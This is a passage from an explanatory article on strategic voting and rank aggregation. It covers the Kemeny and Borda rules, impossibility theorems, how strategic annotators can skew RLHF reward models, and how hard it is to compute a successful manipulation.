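| 5 | A, D, C, B | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 13 | 14 |

D, A, B, C has the smallest total of any ranking, so it is the honest result. Voter 4 then swaps B and C and reports C, B, D, A. This raises the total for D, A, B, C by 1 and lowers the total for C, D, A, B by 1, so the latter is now the smaller of the two. The new result reverses three of voter 4's true pairs instead of four. Voter 4 loses B over C but gains C over D and C over A, so the lie is a gain by distance but not by betweenness.

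The lie works because every majority is 3 to 2 and the majorities form a cycle in which D beats A, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D. A Kemeny ranking has to go against one of these majorities, and at first going against C's win over D gives the least total disagreement with the voters. When voter 4 reverses the result between B and C, B loses to everyone, and other ways of breaking the cycle give equally little disagreement.

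The gain also depends on the tie-break. After the lie, the rankings A, C, D, B and D, A, C, B also have a total of 13, and each reverses five of voter 4's pairs. Voter 4 gains if the tie-break favours rankings that start with C. If it favours another alternative, relabelling the example puts that alternative in C's place. But if the organisers drew lots among the three tied rankings, voter 4 would have 4.33 reversed pairs on average, and honesty would be better.

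### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps some rule other than Kemeny would pass. Eberl and Lederer prove that none can if it meets two very weak conditions. It must be *anonymous*, which means that it treats all voters alike, and *unanimous*, which means that it puts $x$ above $y$ whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategyproof under Kendall tau distance if

- there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or
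- there are four alternatives and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

Borda, Kemeny and Plackett–Luce all meet both conditions. To see this for Plackett–Luce, suppose every ballot ranks $x$ above $y$ but the fit gives $y$ more strength. Swapping the two strengths would make the ballots more probable, because $y$ remains available after $x$ is chosen, and a weaker $y$ makes the other choices in that stretch more likely. This contradicts the fit having maximized the likelihood. The theorem therefore applies to these three rules. Averaging, the fourth rule, takes ratings, so only Gibbard's theorem applies to it.

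Strategyproof rules exist if either unanimity or anonymity is dropped. A rule that always returns the same ranking is strategyproof and anonymous but not unanimous, and a rule that copies one voter's ballot is strategyproof and unanimous but not anonymous.

The impossibility can fail when the number of voters is odd, but this matters little in practice. With four alternatives and either three or five voters, a computer search found rules that satisfy all the conditions. With five or more alternatives and any odd number of voters from three up, the impossibility holds if unanimity is strengthened slightly to require that the result put $x$ above $y$ whenever all voters but one do. Borda with $m$ alternatives meets this stronger condition once there are more than $m$ voters, because each voter who prefers $x$ gives it at least one point more than $y$, while the dissenter can give $y$ at most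 $m-1$ points more than $x$.

A rule is *majority consistent* if it returns the ranking formed by the head-to-head majorities whenever they form one. Kemeny is majority consistent, but Borda isn't, since it put Paul above Peter in Condorcet's election. A second theorem is that no majority-consistent rule is strategyproof under Kendall tau distance when there are at least four alternatives and at least nine voters (excluding 10, 12, 14 and 16).

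Eberl and Lederer prove this by hand, using two nine-voter profiles whose majorities form cycles, so majority consistency alone doesn't determine either result. Small changes to single ballots remove the cycle, and majority consistency then determines the result. Under a strategyproof rule, no voter can gain by making such a change, so each change limits how far the original result can be from that voter's true ranking. Five of these limits leave A, D, C, B as the only possible result for the first profile, and five others leave only D, C, B, A for the second. The profiles differ in a single ballot, from a voter whose true ranking is D, B, A, C. The result reverses three of this voter's pairs if they vote honestly but only two if they lie, so the rule is not strategyproof. For exactly four alternatives, a computer proof extends the theorem to any number of voters from three up.

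### Which rules remain

Athanasoglou and colleagues examine what becomes possible when a rule gives up anonymity, which means treating all voters alike, or *neutrality*, which means treating all alternatives alike. Even if nobody lies, a rule that always returns a single ranking can have both properties only if every prime factor of the number of voters is larger than the number of alternatives. Seven voters and three alternatives meet this condition, but Condorcet's 81 voters do not, because 81 is divisible by 3. If 27 of them submitted A, B, C, another 27 B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, any single ranking would favour some alternative arbitrarily. An even number of voters never meets the condition. In practice, organisers give up a little neutrality by fixing a tie-break order.

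Giving up anonymity allows *semi-dictator rules*, which copy one voter's ranking (the semi-dictator's) except at certain pairs of neighbouring positions, where the other voters decide the order. At least one position must separate these pairs. With five alternatives, the others may decide the order within positions 1–2 and 4–5. If they decided it within positions 1–2 and 3–4 instead, the semi-dictator could gain by moving alternatives from one pair to the other. Semi-dictator rules are strategyproof for any number of voters and alternatives, but with ten alternatives the other voters decide the order of at most three of the 45 pairs of alternatives.

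A computer search found a rule for two voters and four alternatives that is anonymous, strategyproof and unanimous, but not neutral. The rule ranks one designated alternative as low as unanimity allows. Over all 576 profiles, that alternative comes first 36 times and last 300 times, while each of the others comes first 180 times and last 92. Athanasoglou and colleagues suspected that no such rule exists in general, and Eberl and Lederer later proved this for the numbers of voters and alternatives their theorem covers.

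### A proof by computer

For fixed numbers of voters and alternatives, there are finitely many profiles and finitely many rankings a rule could return. Two voters and five alternatives give 14,400 profiles, each with 120 possible results. Eberl and Lederer expressed the existence of a suitable rule as a large logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for each statement of the form "profile $P$ gives result $T$". Some clauses require exactly one result per profile. Others rule out any two results that would let a voter gain by changing their ballot. They enforced anonymity by treating profiles that differ only in who cast which ballot as the same, and unanimity by leaving out results that reverse a pair every voter ranks the same way.

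The formula for this case has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true, showed in under a minute that no such values exist. It did the same for four voters and four alternatives.

Two arguments extend the impossibility from these cases to more alternatives and to multiples of the number of voters. If a suitable rule existed for more alternatives, adding dummy alternatives at the bottom of every ballot, applying the rule and deleting the dummies would give a suitable rule for the smaller case. If a suitable rule existed for a multiple of the number of voters, copying every ballot and applying the rule would give a suitable rule for the original number. A voter's lie would then be a series of lies by the copies, none of which could bring the result closer to the voter's true ranking.

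Such a proof is hard to check by reading. The shortest readable version found for five alternatives is more than 20 pages long and uses strategyproofness over 3,000 times. Eberl and Lederer therefore also verified the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. Readers need to check only that the definitions in Isabelle match the intended ones.

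### How much a voter can gain

A rule that fails these tests may still allow only small gains. Finding a useful lie takes effort, including learning how others will vote, so small gains might not tempt anyone. Eberl and Lederer measure the possible gain by the *incentive ratio*. A voter's utility $u$ is the number of pairs that the result puts in the voter's true order, out of $m(m-1)/2$. The incentive ratio is the largest possible value of

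$$\frac{u(\text{result after lying})}{u(\text{honest result})}$$

over all profiles with $m$ alternatives, however many voters they contain. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. If a voter can go from zero to anything more, the ratio is infinite. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, an extended version of the same paper, gives these values for four or more alternatives:

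| Rule | Incentive ratio | With 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and every other rule that awards points by position | Infinite | Infinite |
| Kemeny | Between $m(m-1)/2-m$ and $m(m-1)/2$ | 35 to 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | $m-2$ | 8 |

A profile of six voters, one for each possible ranking of A, B and C, shows the difference between Borda and Kemeny. Everything ties under both rules. If the tie-break gives C, B, A, the voter whose true ranking is A, B, C has a utility of zero. If this voter reports B, A, C instead, the Borda totals become 7 for B, 6 for C and 5 for A. The result is then B, C, A, which puts B above C as the voter wants and raises the voter's utility to one. Under Kemeny, the same lie doesn't change the result. The voter's true ranking is the reverse of C, B, A, so any other ballot only adds support for that result.

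Kemeny's large ratio comes from voters who start with a utility of one. In the proof, two very different rankings tie for the smallest total distance, and the tie-break chooses the one a particular voter likes less. That voter's ballot is one swap of neighbouring alternatives away from the exact reverse of the chosen ranking. Making the swap adds 1 to the chosen ranking's total distance and subtracts 1 from the other's, so the other ranking wins. With ten alternatives, this raises the voter's utility from 1 to 35.

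These theorems do not give a ratio for Plackett–Luce, which neither awards points by position nor minimises a distance. For three alternatives, the example with six voters shows that the ratio is infinite. After the same lie, the fitted strengths are about 0.386 for B, 0.325 for C and 0.289 for A, so the voter again goes from zero to one. Bradley–Terry fitted to complete rankings, broken into pairs, gives the Borda order, so its ratio is infinite for three or more alternatives.

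The *Minimal Compromise rule* sorts alternatives by the worst position any voter gives them, so an alternative that nobody ranks below third beats one that somebody ranks fourth. Lederer proved that any unanimous rule that scores each alternative only by how often it appears at each position has a ratio of at least $m-2$.

A low ratio doesn't make the rule robust, however. In the seven-voter example from the previous section, A and B tie because neither is ever below second, and a single ballot of B, C, A puts B clearly first. A data poisoner could give any leading alternative the lowest score by adding one ballot that ranks it last. In a large group, someone will probably rank each alternative last anyway. Every score is then zero and the tie-break order decides the whole result, so nobody can gain by lying and honest ballots hardly matter.

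Measuring gains as ratios can also mislead. Plurality, which counts only first places, has an infinite ratio because a voter can go from zero pairs to some. But Lederer notes that a plurality voter can gain at most $m-2$ pairs. With ten alternatives that is 8 pairs, compared with 34 under Kemeny in the worst case. Kemeny therefore looks safer than plurality by ratio, even though a voter can gain more pairs under it. Lederer also gives a profile in which a Borda voter goes from zero to roughly $m^2/4$ pairs, but it contains every possible ranking once, which requires 3,628,800 voters with ten alternatives.

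All of these worst cases rely on exact or near ties, and ordinary data may contain none that matter. One false ballot changes the margin between two alternatives by at most two votes. If the majorities form a ranking and every margin is at least three votes, no single voter can change the Kemeny result. Under Borda, one ballot changes the gap between two totals by at most $2(m-1)$ points, or 18 with ten alternatives. If every gap is larger than that, a single voter can gain nothing, even though Borda's incentive ratio is infinite. The ratios therefore can't show which rule is safer on ordinary data. That depends on how often close contests occur in simulated and real ballots.

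## Theorems about strategic annotators in language model training

The theorems in the last section assume that every voter ranks the same short list. In language model training, each annotator sees a small sample of prompts, usually with two answers to each. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons, and that model must also score answers nobody has compared. A false vote on one prompt can therefore change the language model's answers to other prompts.

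Most theoretical work on this problem uses a linear reward. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, such as its length or whether it includes a warning, and its reward is the weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with the same weights $\theta$ for every prompt. Suppose annotators compare recipes that differ only in whether they include a safety warning, and 60 percent of the votes favour the warning. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the warning a weight of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The reward model then favours warnings in medical answers by the same amount, although nobody voted on medical answers. An annotator who finds warnings in recipes silly but wants them in medical answers therefore has a reason to vote for the recipes that include them.

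### Hidden differences between annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Often it is who the annotator is. In their example, a company builds a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

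Nobody in this example lies, and with only two options nobody could gain under Borda by lying. The warning about misreporting rests on the theorem that a single reward model ranks answers by Borda count, combined with earlier work on manipulating Borda. But another of their examples, which they use for a different purpose, leaves room for a profitable lie:

| Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
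|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A has an average value of 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. But B beats C in 90 percent of comparisons, while A beats C in only 60 percent. Averaged over both rivals, B wins 65 percent of the time and A wins 60 percent, so the reward model scores B highest. If some of A's supporters, just over 10 percent of all annotators, falsely voted for C over B, A would come first and the average value of the top answer would rise from 2.8 to 6. Lying can therefore help annotators as a group, and a method that prevents it doesn't necessarily give better results.

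More data of the same kind would not reveal the average values. Suppose half of the annotators value B at 3 more than A and the other half value it at 1 less. The votes split evenly, as they would if the first half valued B at 1 more and the second half at 3 less. But B has the higher average in the first case, and A has the higher average in the second.

Developers could still apply a different rule to the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only rule awarding points by position that can be computed from just the share of votes in each pair. Copeland's rule can also be computed from those shares, and so can Kemeny, because its total distance is a sum over pairs. If everyone in the example voted honestly, Kemeny would put A first.

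### What one strategic annotator can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give each of $k$ annotators their own weights $\theta_i$ and a fixed set of $n$ comparisons. An honest annotator chooses between two answers with the Bradley–Terry probability for their true weights, so they sometimes vote for the answer they like less. A strategic annotator votes as an honest person with different weights would. Each annotator wants the trained model's answers to score well on their true weights. The developer wants to maximize the average of these scores, which economists call *social welfare*.

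The analysis covers two methods proposed by other researchers and assumes that both can estimate each annotator's weights separately. Pessimistic social welfare averages the annotators' rewards, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. With unlimited data, it becomes plain averaging. MaxMin-RLHF instead maximises the score of the least satisfied annotator.

A small example shows that neither is strategyproof. The system must choose between answer A, with features (½, ½), and answer B, with features (¾, 0). Annotator 1 has weights (1, 0) and annotator 2 has weights (0, 1). Both give A a score of ½, while annotator 1 gives B ¾ and annotator 2 gives it 0. Averaging selects A. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), their reported score for A falls to 0. The totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B, so the system selects B. Annotator 1's true score rises from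 ½ to ¾.

For MaxMin-RLHF, let annotator 2's weights be (½, ½), so that A is worth ½ to them and B is worth ⅜. If both annotators report honestly, the system chooses A, which gives each of them ½. After the same lie, B has the higher minimum. Kleine Buening and colleagues have the system switch entirely to B, but a system that can mix its answers would do better by giving B four times in seven. Annotator 1 would still gain from the lie under mixing, averaging about 0.64.

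The damage can be far greater than this. In an example with eleven annotators and three features, ten annotators place a weight of 1 on the first feature and the eleventh places a weight of 1 on the second. They care about nothing else, so nobody values the third feature. Answer A has 0.99 units of the first feature. Answer B has 0.01 units of the second and 1 unit of the third. A is worth 9.9 in total and B only 0.01. But if the eleventh annotator claims a weight of 10 on the third feature, B appears to be worth 10. The system then selects B, which gains the eleventh annotator 0.01 and reduces total welfare from 9.9 to 0.01.

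Annotators can report a large weight through ordinary votes by being very consistent. When comparing A and B directly, each of the ten honest annotators picks A about 73 percent of the time. The eleventh picks B almost every time, and the fit turns this consistency into a strong preference.

The result is less alarming for ordinary RLHF than it may appear, because the liar must be able to claim a preference as strong as the other ten annotators' combined. If the method rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, A would win by 9.9 to 1. Most developers also pool the votes instead of fitting a reward for each annotator. If the pooled data were comparisons between A and B, the lie would reduce A's share of the votes from 71 to 66 percent, and A would still score higher.

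Removing every incentive to lie can also reduce social welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare in the worst case, or 1 percent with 100 annotators. The proof uses a single prompt and gives each answer its own feature, so that annotators can have any preferences, as voters can. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must then either follow one annotator or never choose more than two of the answers. The annotator it follows may have a favourite that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to everybody.

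Choosing an annotator at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of $k$ annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. Whoever the system chooses gets their favourite, for a total value of about 1, although the shared second choice would give nearly $k$.

### A median of reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), fits weights to each annotator's votes and finds a range of plausible values around them. It then takes the median weight across annotators for each feature. Different plausible values give different medians, so the method scores each possible policy by its worst case across these medians and trains the model towards the policy with the highest score.

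The crucial assumption is that the trained model can adjust the average amount of each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each feature's median weight, raising the feature as far as possible if the median is positive and lowering it as far as possible if the median is negative. As with median ratings, an annotator who disagrees with that sign can't change it by misreporting. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof.

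Without that assumption, the median has the same weakness as the median ratings in the earlier example, where a rater lied about one alternative to help another. Take answers A and B from the two-feature example again, with three annotators:

| | Weights | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Annotator 3 | (0.6, 1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |

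The median weights are (0.6, 0.4), which give A a score of 0.5 and B 0.45, so A wins. If annotator 1 reports a weight of 0 on the second feature, that feature's median weight falls to 0, and B wins by 0.45 to 0.3. The lie works because the system can't increase the first feature without reducing the second. Many features of real answers conflict in this way, such as detail and brevity.

Even when the assumption holds, developers must estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy votes, and an error can put a weight on the wrong side of zero. The guarantee is therefore approximate. With $d$ features, annotator $i$ can gain at most a constant times

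$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if the annotator's comparisons say little about some of the policies that training might produce. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must be informative about every policy that a lie could lead to, whereas guarantees for honest annotators usually depend only on how well the data cover the best policy.

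The corresponding bound on lost social welfare has two parts. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of coverage, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first part comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of annotators, $k$, grows. The second comes from estimation error, which the bound multiplies by $k$. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second part, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The factor of $k$ remains even if all annotators agree. This factor may come from the method of proof, since the only lower bound given for this setting is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which doesn't include it.

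The first part also depends on the median approaching the mean as more annotators join, which happens if their weights are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80 percent of users value a mention of the grant at −0.2 and the rest value it at 3. The mean is 0.44, so mentioning the grant maximises social welfare. But the median is −0.2 no matter how many users take part, so the chatbot would leave the grant out.

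### Charging annotators for their influence

Another approach lets annotators report strong opinions but charges them for the effect. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask each annotator to give every answer a probability instead of choosing one. They consider a family of rules for combining these probabilities. The rule at one extreme takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1.

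Suppose one annotator gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest probabilities for the two answers are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to a combined opinion of ⅓ and ⅔. If the first annotator falsely reports 13/15 and 2/15, the combined opinion becomes exactly 0.6 and 0.4, no matter how many other annotators there are.

To prevent this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The rule chooses the result with the smallest total distance $d$ from everyone's reported opinions. If $P_j$ is annotator $j$'s report and $P^{*}$ the result, annotator $i$ pays

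$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,P^{*})-\min_{p}\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,p).$$

This is the harm that annotator $i$ does to the others, compared with the result they would have had without annotator $i$. Annotator $i$'s report cannot change the second term. The first term plus the annotator's own distance from the result is the total distance for the whole group. The rule minimises that total for the reported opinions, so each annotator does best by reporting their true opinion.

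The three ratings from Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this if we measure loss by squared distance, so that the mean minimizes total loss. The true opinions are 6, 6 and 3. If the third person reports 3, the mean is 5. Their own loss is 4, and they pay 2 because the others lose 1 each. If they report 0, the mean is 4. Their own loss falls to 1, but their payment rises to 8. Their loss and payment therefore add up to 6 if they report honestly and 9 if they report 0.

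The calculation assumes that one unit of distance is worth one unit of money to everyone. If the third person cared ten times as much about the result, honesty would cost them 42 and lying 18. If they didn't care at all, their best report would be 6, because they would pay nothing for agreeing with the others. People have a reason to exaggerate if the charge is too small and to copy the majority if it is too large. Honest disagreement is also expensive, since the third person pays 2 for an honest report while the other two pay 0.5 each.

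Coalitions can also still gain. If the two people whose opinion is 6 both report 7.5, the mean rises to 6, and each person's loss plus charge falls from 1.5 to about 1.13, because each one's lie reduces the other's charge.

Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose such charges through taxes, or that a large AI company could build them into its payments to annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A volunteer on a public website could leave instead of paying, and contractors might object to losing wages for an unpopular opinion. Park and colleagues' experiments measure how well personalised reward models predict people's choices between summaries, and don't test the payments.

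Developers could also train a neural network to set the rule and the charges, penalising it whenever a simulated annotator gains by lying. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the simulated annotator may miss the best lies, so the network can look strategyproof in training but fail against someone who searches harder.

### When a vote carries only a direction

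In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proved a much more favourable result about ordinary RLHF with pooled votes in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They start from *voting by issues*, where each issue is a prompt with two possible answers. Annotators vote for one of the two, and a rule decides how often the model should give each answer. The rule can differ between issues, but an extra vote for an answer must never make it less frequent. Voting by issues is strategyproof because an annotator's welfare is a sum over the issues, and a false vote can only shift the result on its own issue away from the answer the annotator prefers.

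RLHF doesn't decide each prompt separately, because all prompts share the same weights. The link comes from the likelihood equation. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of the two answers on issue $z$, let $\mu_z$ be the share of votes for the first answer, and let $q_z$ be how often the issue appears in training. The fitted weights $\theta$ satisfy

$$\sum_z q_z\,\big(\mu_z-\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha_z)\big)\,\alpha_z=0.$$

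This equation applies the condition that actual wins equal expected wins to each feature instead of each alternative. Suppose users meet the same mix of issues as the annotators did, and the model gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha_z)$. Multiplying the equation by any annotator's true weights shows that this person's total welfare is the same as if the system had answered each prompt by picking an annotator at random and following their vote. The model can differ from this random procedure on individual prompts, but the differences cancel out in the total. If annotators always vote for the answer they prefer, or always for the one they pretend to prefer, no one can gain by lying.

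The result changes if votes are noisy. In the Pell Grant example, a user who values a mention of the grant at −0.2 votes for it 45 percent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and one who values it at 3 votes for it 95 percent of the time. Overall, 55 percent of the votes favour mentioning the grant, even though 80 percent of users would rather not see it, because noisy votes reflect how strongly people feel. But if the high-income users always vote against the grant, the share of votes for mentioning it falls to 19 percent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator with noisy votes always gains by acting as if their preferences were stronger than they are. A bigger exaggeration is always slightly better, so no exaggeration is optimal. The possible gain shrinks exponentially as honest votes become more decisive.

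This explains why the theorem is compatible with the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out. In the examples above, the liar truly prefers B to A. The false weights change only the strength of that preference, from ¼ to ¾ in the two-feature example and from 0.01 to 10 in the example with eleven annotators. If annotators could only vote for A or B, and every vote counted equally, these liars would have no reason to lie.

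The Borda example from Siththaranjan and colleagues needs a different explanation, because there A's supporters do reverse a vote, choosing C over B. They gain if the trained model always gives the answer with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two answers at a time and picks the better one only with a certain probability. The lie then hurts A's supporters, because they lose more from getting C instead of B than they gain on A. This assumption corresponds to $\beta=1$ in the first section's training formula, with two answers that are equally likely before training. If training favours high scores more strongly, the model gives the top-scoring answer more often, and the lie can benefit A's supporters again.

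The annotators must also vote on the same mix of issues that users will meet. This condition fails when an annotator votes for warnings in recipes to get them in medical answers. If nobody votes on medical answers, a false vote on recipes can benefit the annotator even when the vote gives only a direction.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also reduce welfare when everyone is honest. If all users of the college chatbot vote decisively, it mentions the grant 20 percent of the time. Average welfare is then lower than if the chatbot tossed a coin, because the few who want the information want it so much. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that picking annotators at random can lose almost all of the possible social welfare in cases like this. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. Some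 of the 2,387 annotators in the last set were still worse off than under random answers. These tests compared only the results of honest choices.

### What annotators know and want

A strategyproof method gives annotators no reason to lie, however much they know. But harmful lies often require knowledge. To ruin the result in the example with eleven annotators, the liar has to know which feature nobody else cares about and roughly how strong the others' preferences are. Annotators rarely know what features a reward model has learned or see one another's votes.

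An annotator can exaggerate without such knowledge by always voting for the answer they prefer, which is what most instructions ask for. Under the noisy model, an honest user who slightly dislikes mentions of the grant would vote for them 45 percent of the time, and one who always votes against them counts as a manipulator. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying by these probabilities instead of by individual votes because someone who changes a vote may be correcting a mistake. But an annotator who makes fewer mistakes would also vote more consistently, and no one can tell from the data whether an annotator is being careful or exaggerating.

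All these models assume that annotators care how the trained model behaves. That is plausible for the users of the college chatbot, but less so for a contractor who labels answers for a product they will never use. One person's votes are usually a tiny share of the data, so the effort of planning a lie, or the risk of failing an employer's quality checks, could easily outweigh the gain.

Strategyproofness doesn't stop data poisoners, even though they care about the result. It ensures only that people can't gain by voting against their real preferences, and someone hired to promote a product can simply vote for it on every prompt. Under the conditions of Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem, a group that casts 5 percent of the votes on every issue affects total welfare as much as if it decided 5 percent of the answers.

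## How hard it is to compute a successful lie

A voter who could gain by lying still has to find a lie that works. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that the difficulty of computing one might protect an election, even when such a lie exists.

The usual test is whether an algorithm can find the lie in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. An NP-hard problem is *NP-complete* if its own solutions are also quick to check. Problems that are complete for the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* are probably harder. Even checking a proposed solution to one of them means solving an NP-complete problem, as de Haan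 (2016) explains in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*. Most of this research assumes that liars know everyone else's ballots.

### Borda with one liar

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that a single liar can manipulate Borda with a simple greedy method:

1. Add up the points from everyone else's ballots.
2. Put the favourite first.
3. Rank the rivals in reverse order of their points, so that the strongest comes last.

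We can run the greedy method on an example from *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021). Two voters rank A, B, C, D, two rank B, A, C, D, and one ranks B, C, A, D. A sixth voter's true ranking is A, B, C, D. The method gives the ballot A, D, C, B.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the other five | 11 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| After the honest ballot A, B, C, D | 14 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
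| After the greedy ballot A, D, C, B | 14 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

The lie makes A win, and the full result is now the liar's true ranking.

If the greedy ballot fails, every other ballot fails too. Suppose it gives some rival X $k$ points and X still beats the favourite. The $k$ rivals below X on the ballot all started with at least as many points as X. Any other ballot must give $k$ points or more to at least one of these $k+1$ rivals, counting X, and that rival would then beat the favourite as well.

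### Borda with a coalition

Two liars have a much harder problem than one because they must coordinate their ballots. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proved that deciding whether two liars can make a given alternative win is NP-complete.

One of their examples shows why the problem is hard. Two honest voters submit C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D, which gives A 3 points, B 4, C 5 and D none. Two liars want D to win, and ties go in their favour. If both put D first, it has 6 points, so A can take at most 3 more, B at most 2 and C at most 1. These limits add up to 6, which is exactly how many points the liars must give the three rivals, because each liar gives them 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The only solution is for one liar to submit D, B, A, C and the other D, A, C, B, which gives A 1 and 2 points, B 2 and 0, and C 0 and 1. With many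 alternatives, the liars must solve the problem of pairing up two lists of numbers to reach a set of exact totals, which scheduling researchers had already proved NP-complete.

Liars could instead run the greedy method repeatedly, updating the points after each ballot. This procedure, called Reverse, produces D, A, B, C twice in the example. A then has 7 points to D's 6, so the liars need a third ballot. But Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved in 2008 that Reverse never needs more than one liar above the minimum. A coalition that can recruit one extra member therefore doesn't need to solve the hard problem.

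Davies and colleagues also found better methods. They proved that liars can initially ignore the rule that each ballot must use each number of points once. As long as the coalition uses each number as many times as it has ballots, it can always rearrange them into proper ballots. Their Largest Fit method therefore gives the largest remaining number of points to whichever rival has the lowest total so far. Average Fit also takes into account how many ballots must still give points to each rival.

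The tests used elections with 4 to 128 alternatives and 4 to 128 honest voters. In half of them, every ranking was equally likely. In the rest, each ballot made identical ballots more likely, as happens when voters influence one another. A slower exact program found the smallest possible coalition in nearly every case, and the table shows how often each method matched that size.

| Method | Independent ballots | Similar ballots |
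|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | Over 99% |

Average Fit matched the exact program in all 6,700 elections with four alternatives, and in 98 percent of the independent-ballot elections with 128 alternatives. A coalition can often confirm that it is as small as possible. If another method needs one liar fewer than Reverse, no smaller coalition can succeed. In *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010), Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues used this check and found a provably smallest coalition in 99 percent of more than 60,000 random elections.

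Larger coalitions may not need to calculate anything. In the example with D, the two successful ballots are the honest ballots reversed. Shen, Tang and Deng (2020), in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, prove that two liars facing two honest voters always succeed if each reverses a different honest ballot and then moves the favourite to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give every alternative $m-1$ points, and moving the favourite up never gives a rival more points, so the favourite at least ties for first. If one of the honest votes counts for more than the other three, the problem becomes NP-hard. Shen and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the problem is hard exactly when the honest votes outweigh the coalition's.

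### Computing the Kemeny result

Under Kemeny, computing the ranking is NP-hard even when all ballots are honest, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also proved in 1989. With two voters the problem is easy, since either ballot is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard with only four voters, and asked whether the same holds for three. That question stayed open for 25 years, until Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, published a proof that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had found in about four hours. Peters simplified the proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the same result independently. Computing a Kemeny ranking is therefore NP-hard for every fixed number of voters of three or more.

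Both proofs start from Max Cut, the NP-complete problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters replaces each point with six large blocks of alternatives, arranged so that exactly two orders of the blocks have the fewest disagreements with the votes. One order puts the point in the left group, and the other puts it in the right. Each link becomes two more alternatives, which add fewer disagreements if the link's ends are in different groups. Anyone who could quickly compute the Kemeny ranking could read the best division from it.

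Madarasi shows that the Kemeny result is easy to find if more than two thirds of voters agree about every pair, because the majorities then form a ranking, and that ranking is the Kemeny result. The majorities can't form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each ballot can agree with at most two of these three results, so their average support is at most two thirds. If some pairs have support of two thirds or less, finding the Kemeny result can be NP-hard.

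The computation is also manageable with few alternatives. The best order for the alternatives at the top of a ranking doesn't depend on how the rest are arranged, so a program can find the best order for each set of two, then each set of three, and so on. Ten alternatives have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, which is still easy for a computer.

### Three goals under Kemeny

The difficulty of manipulating Kemeny depends on what the liars want.

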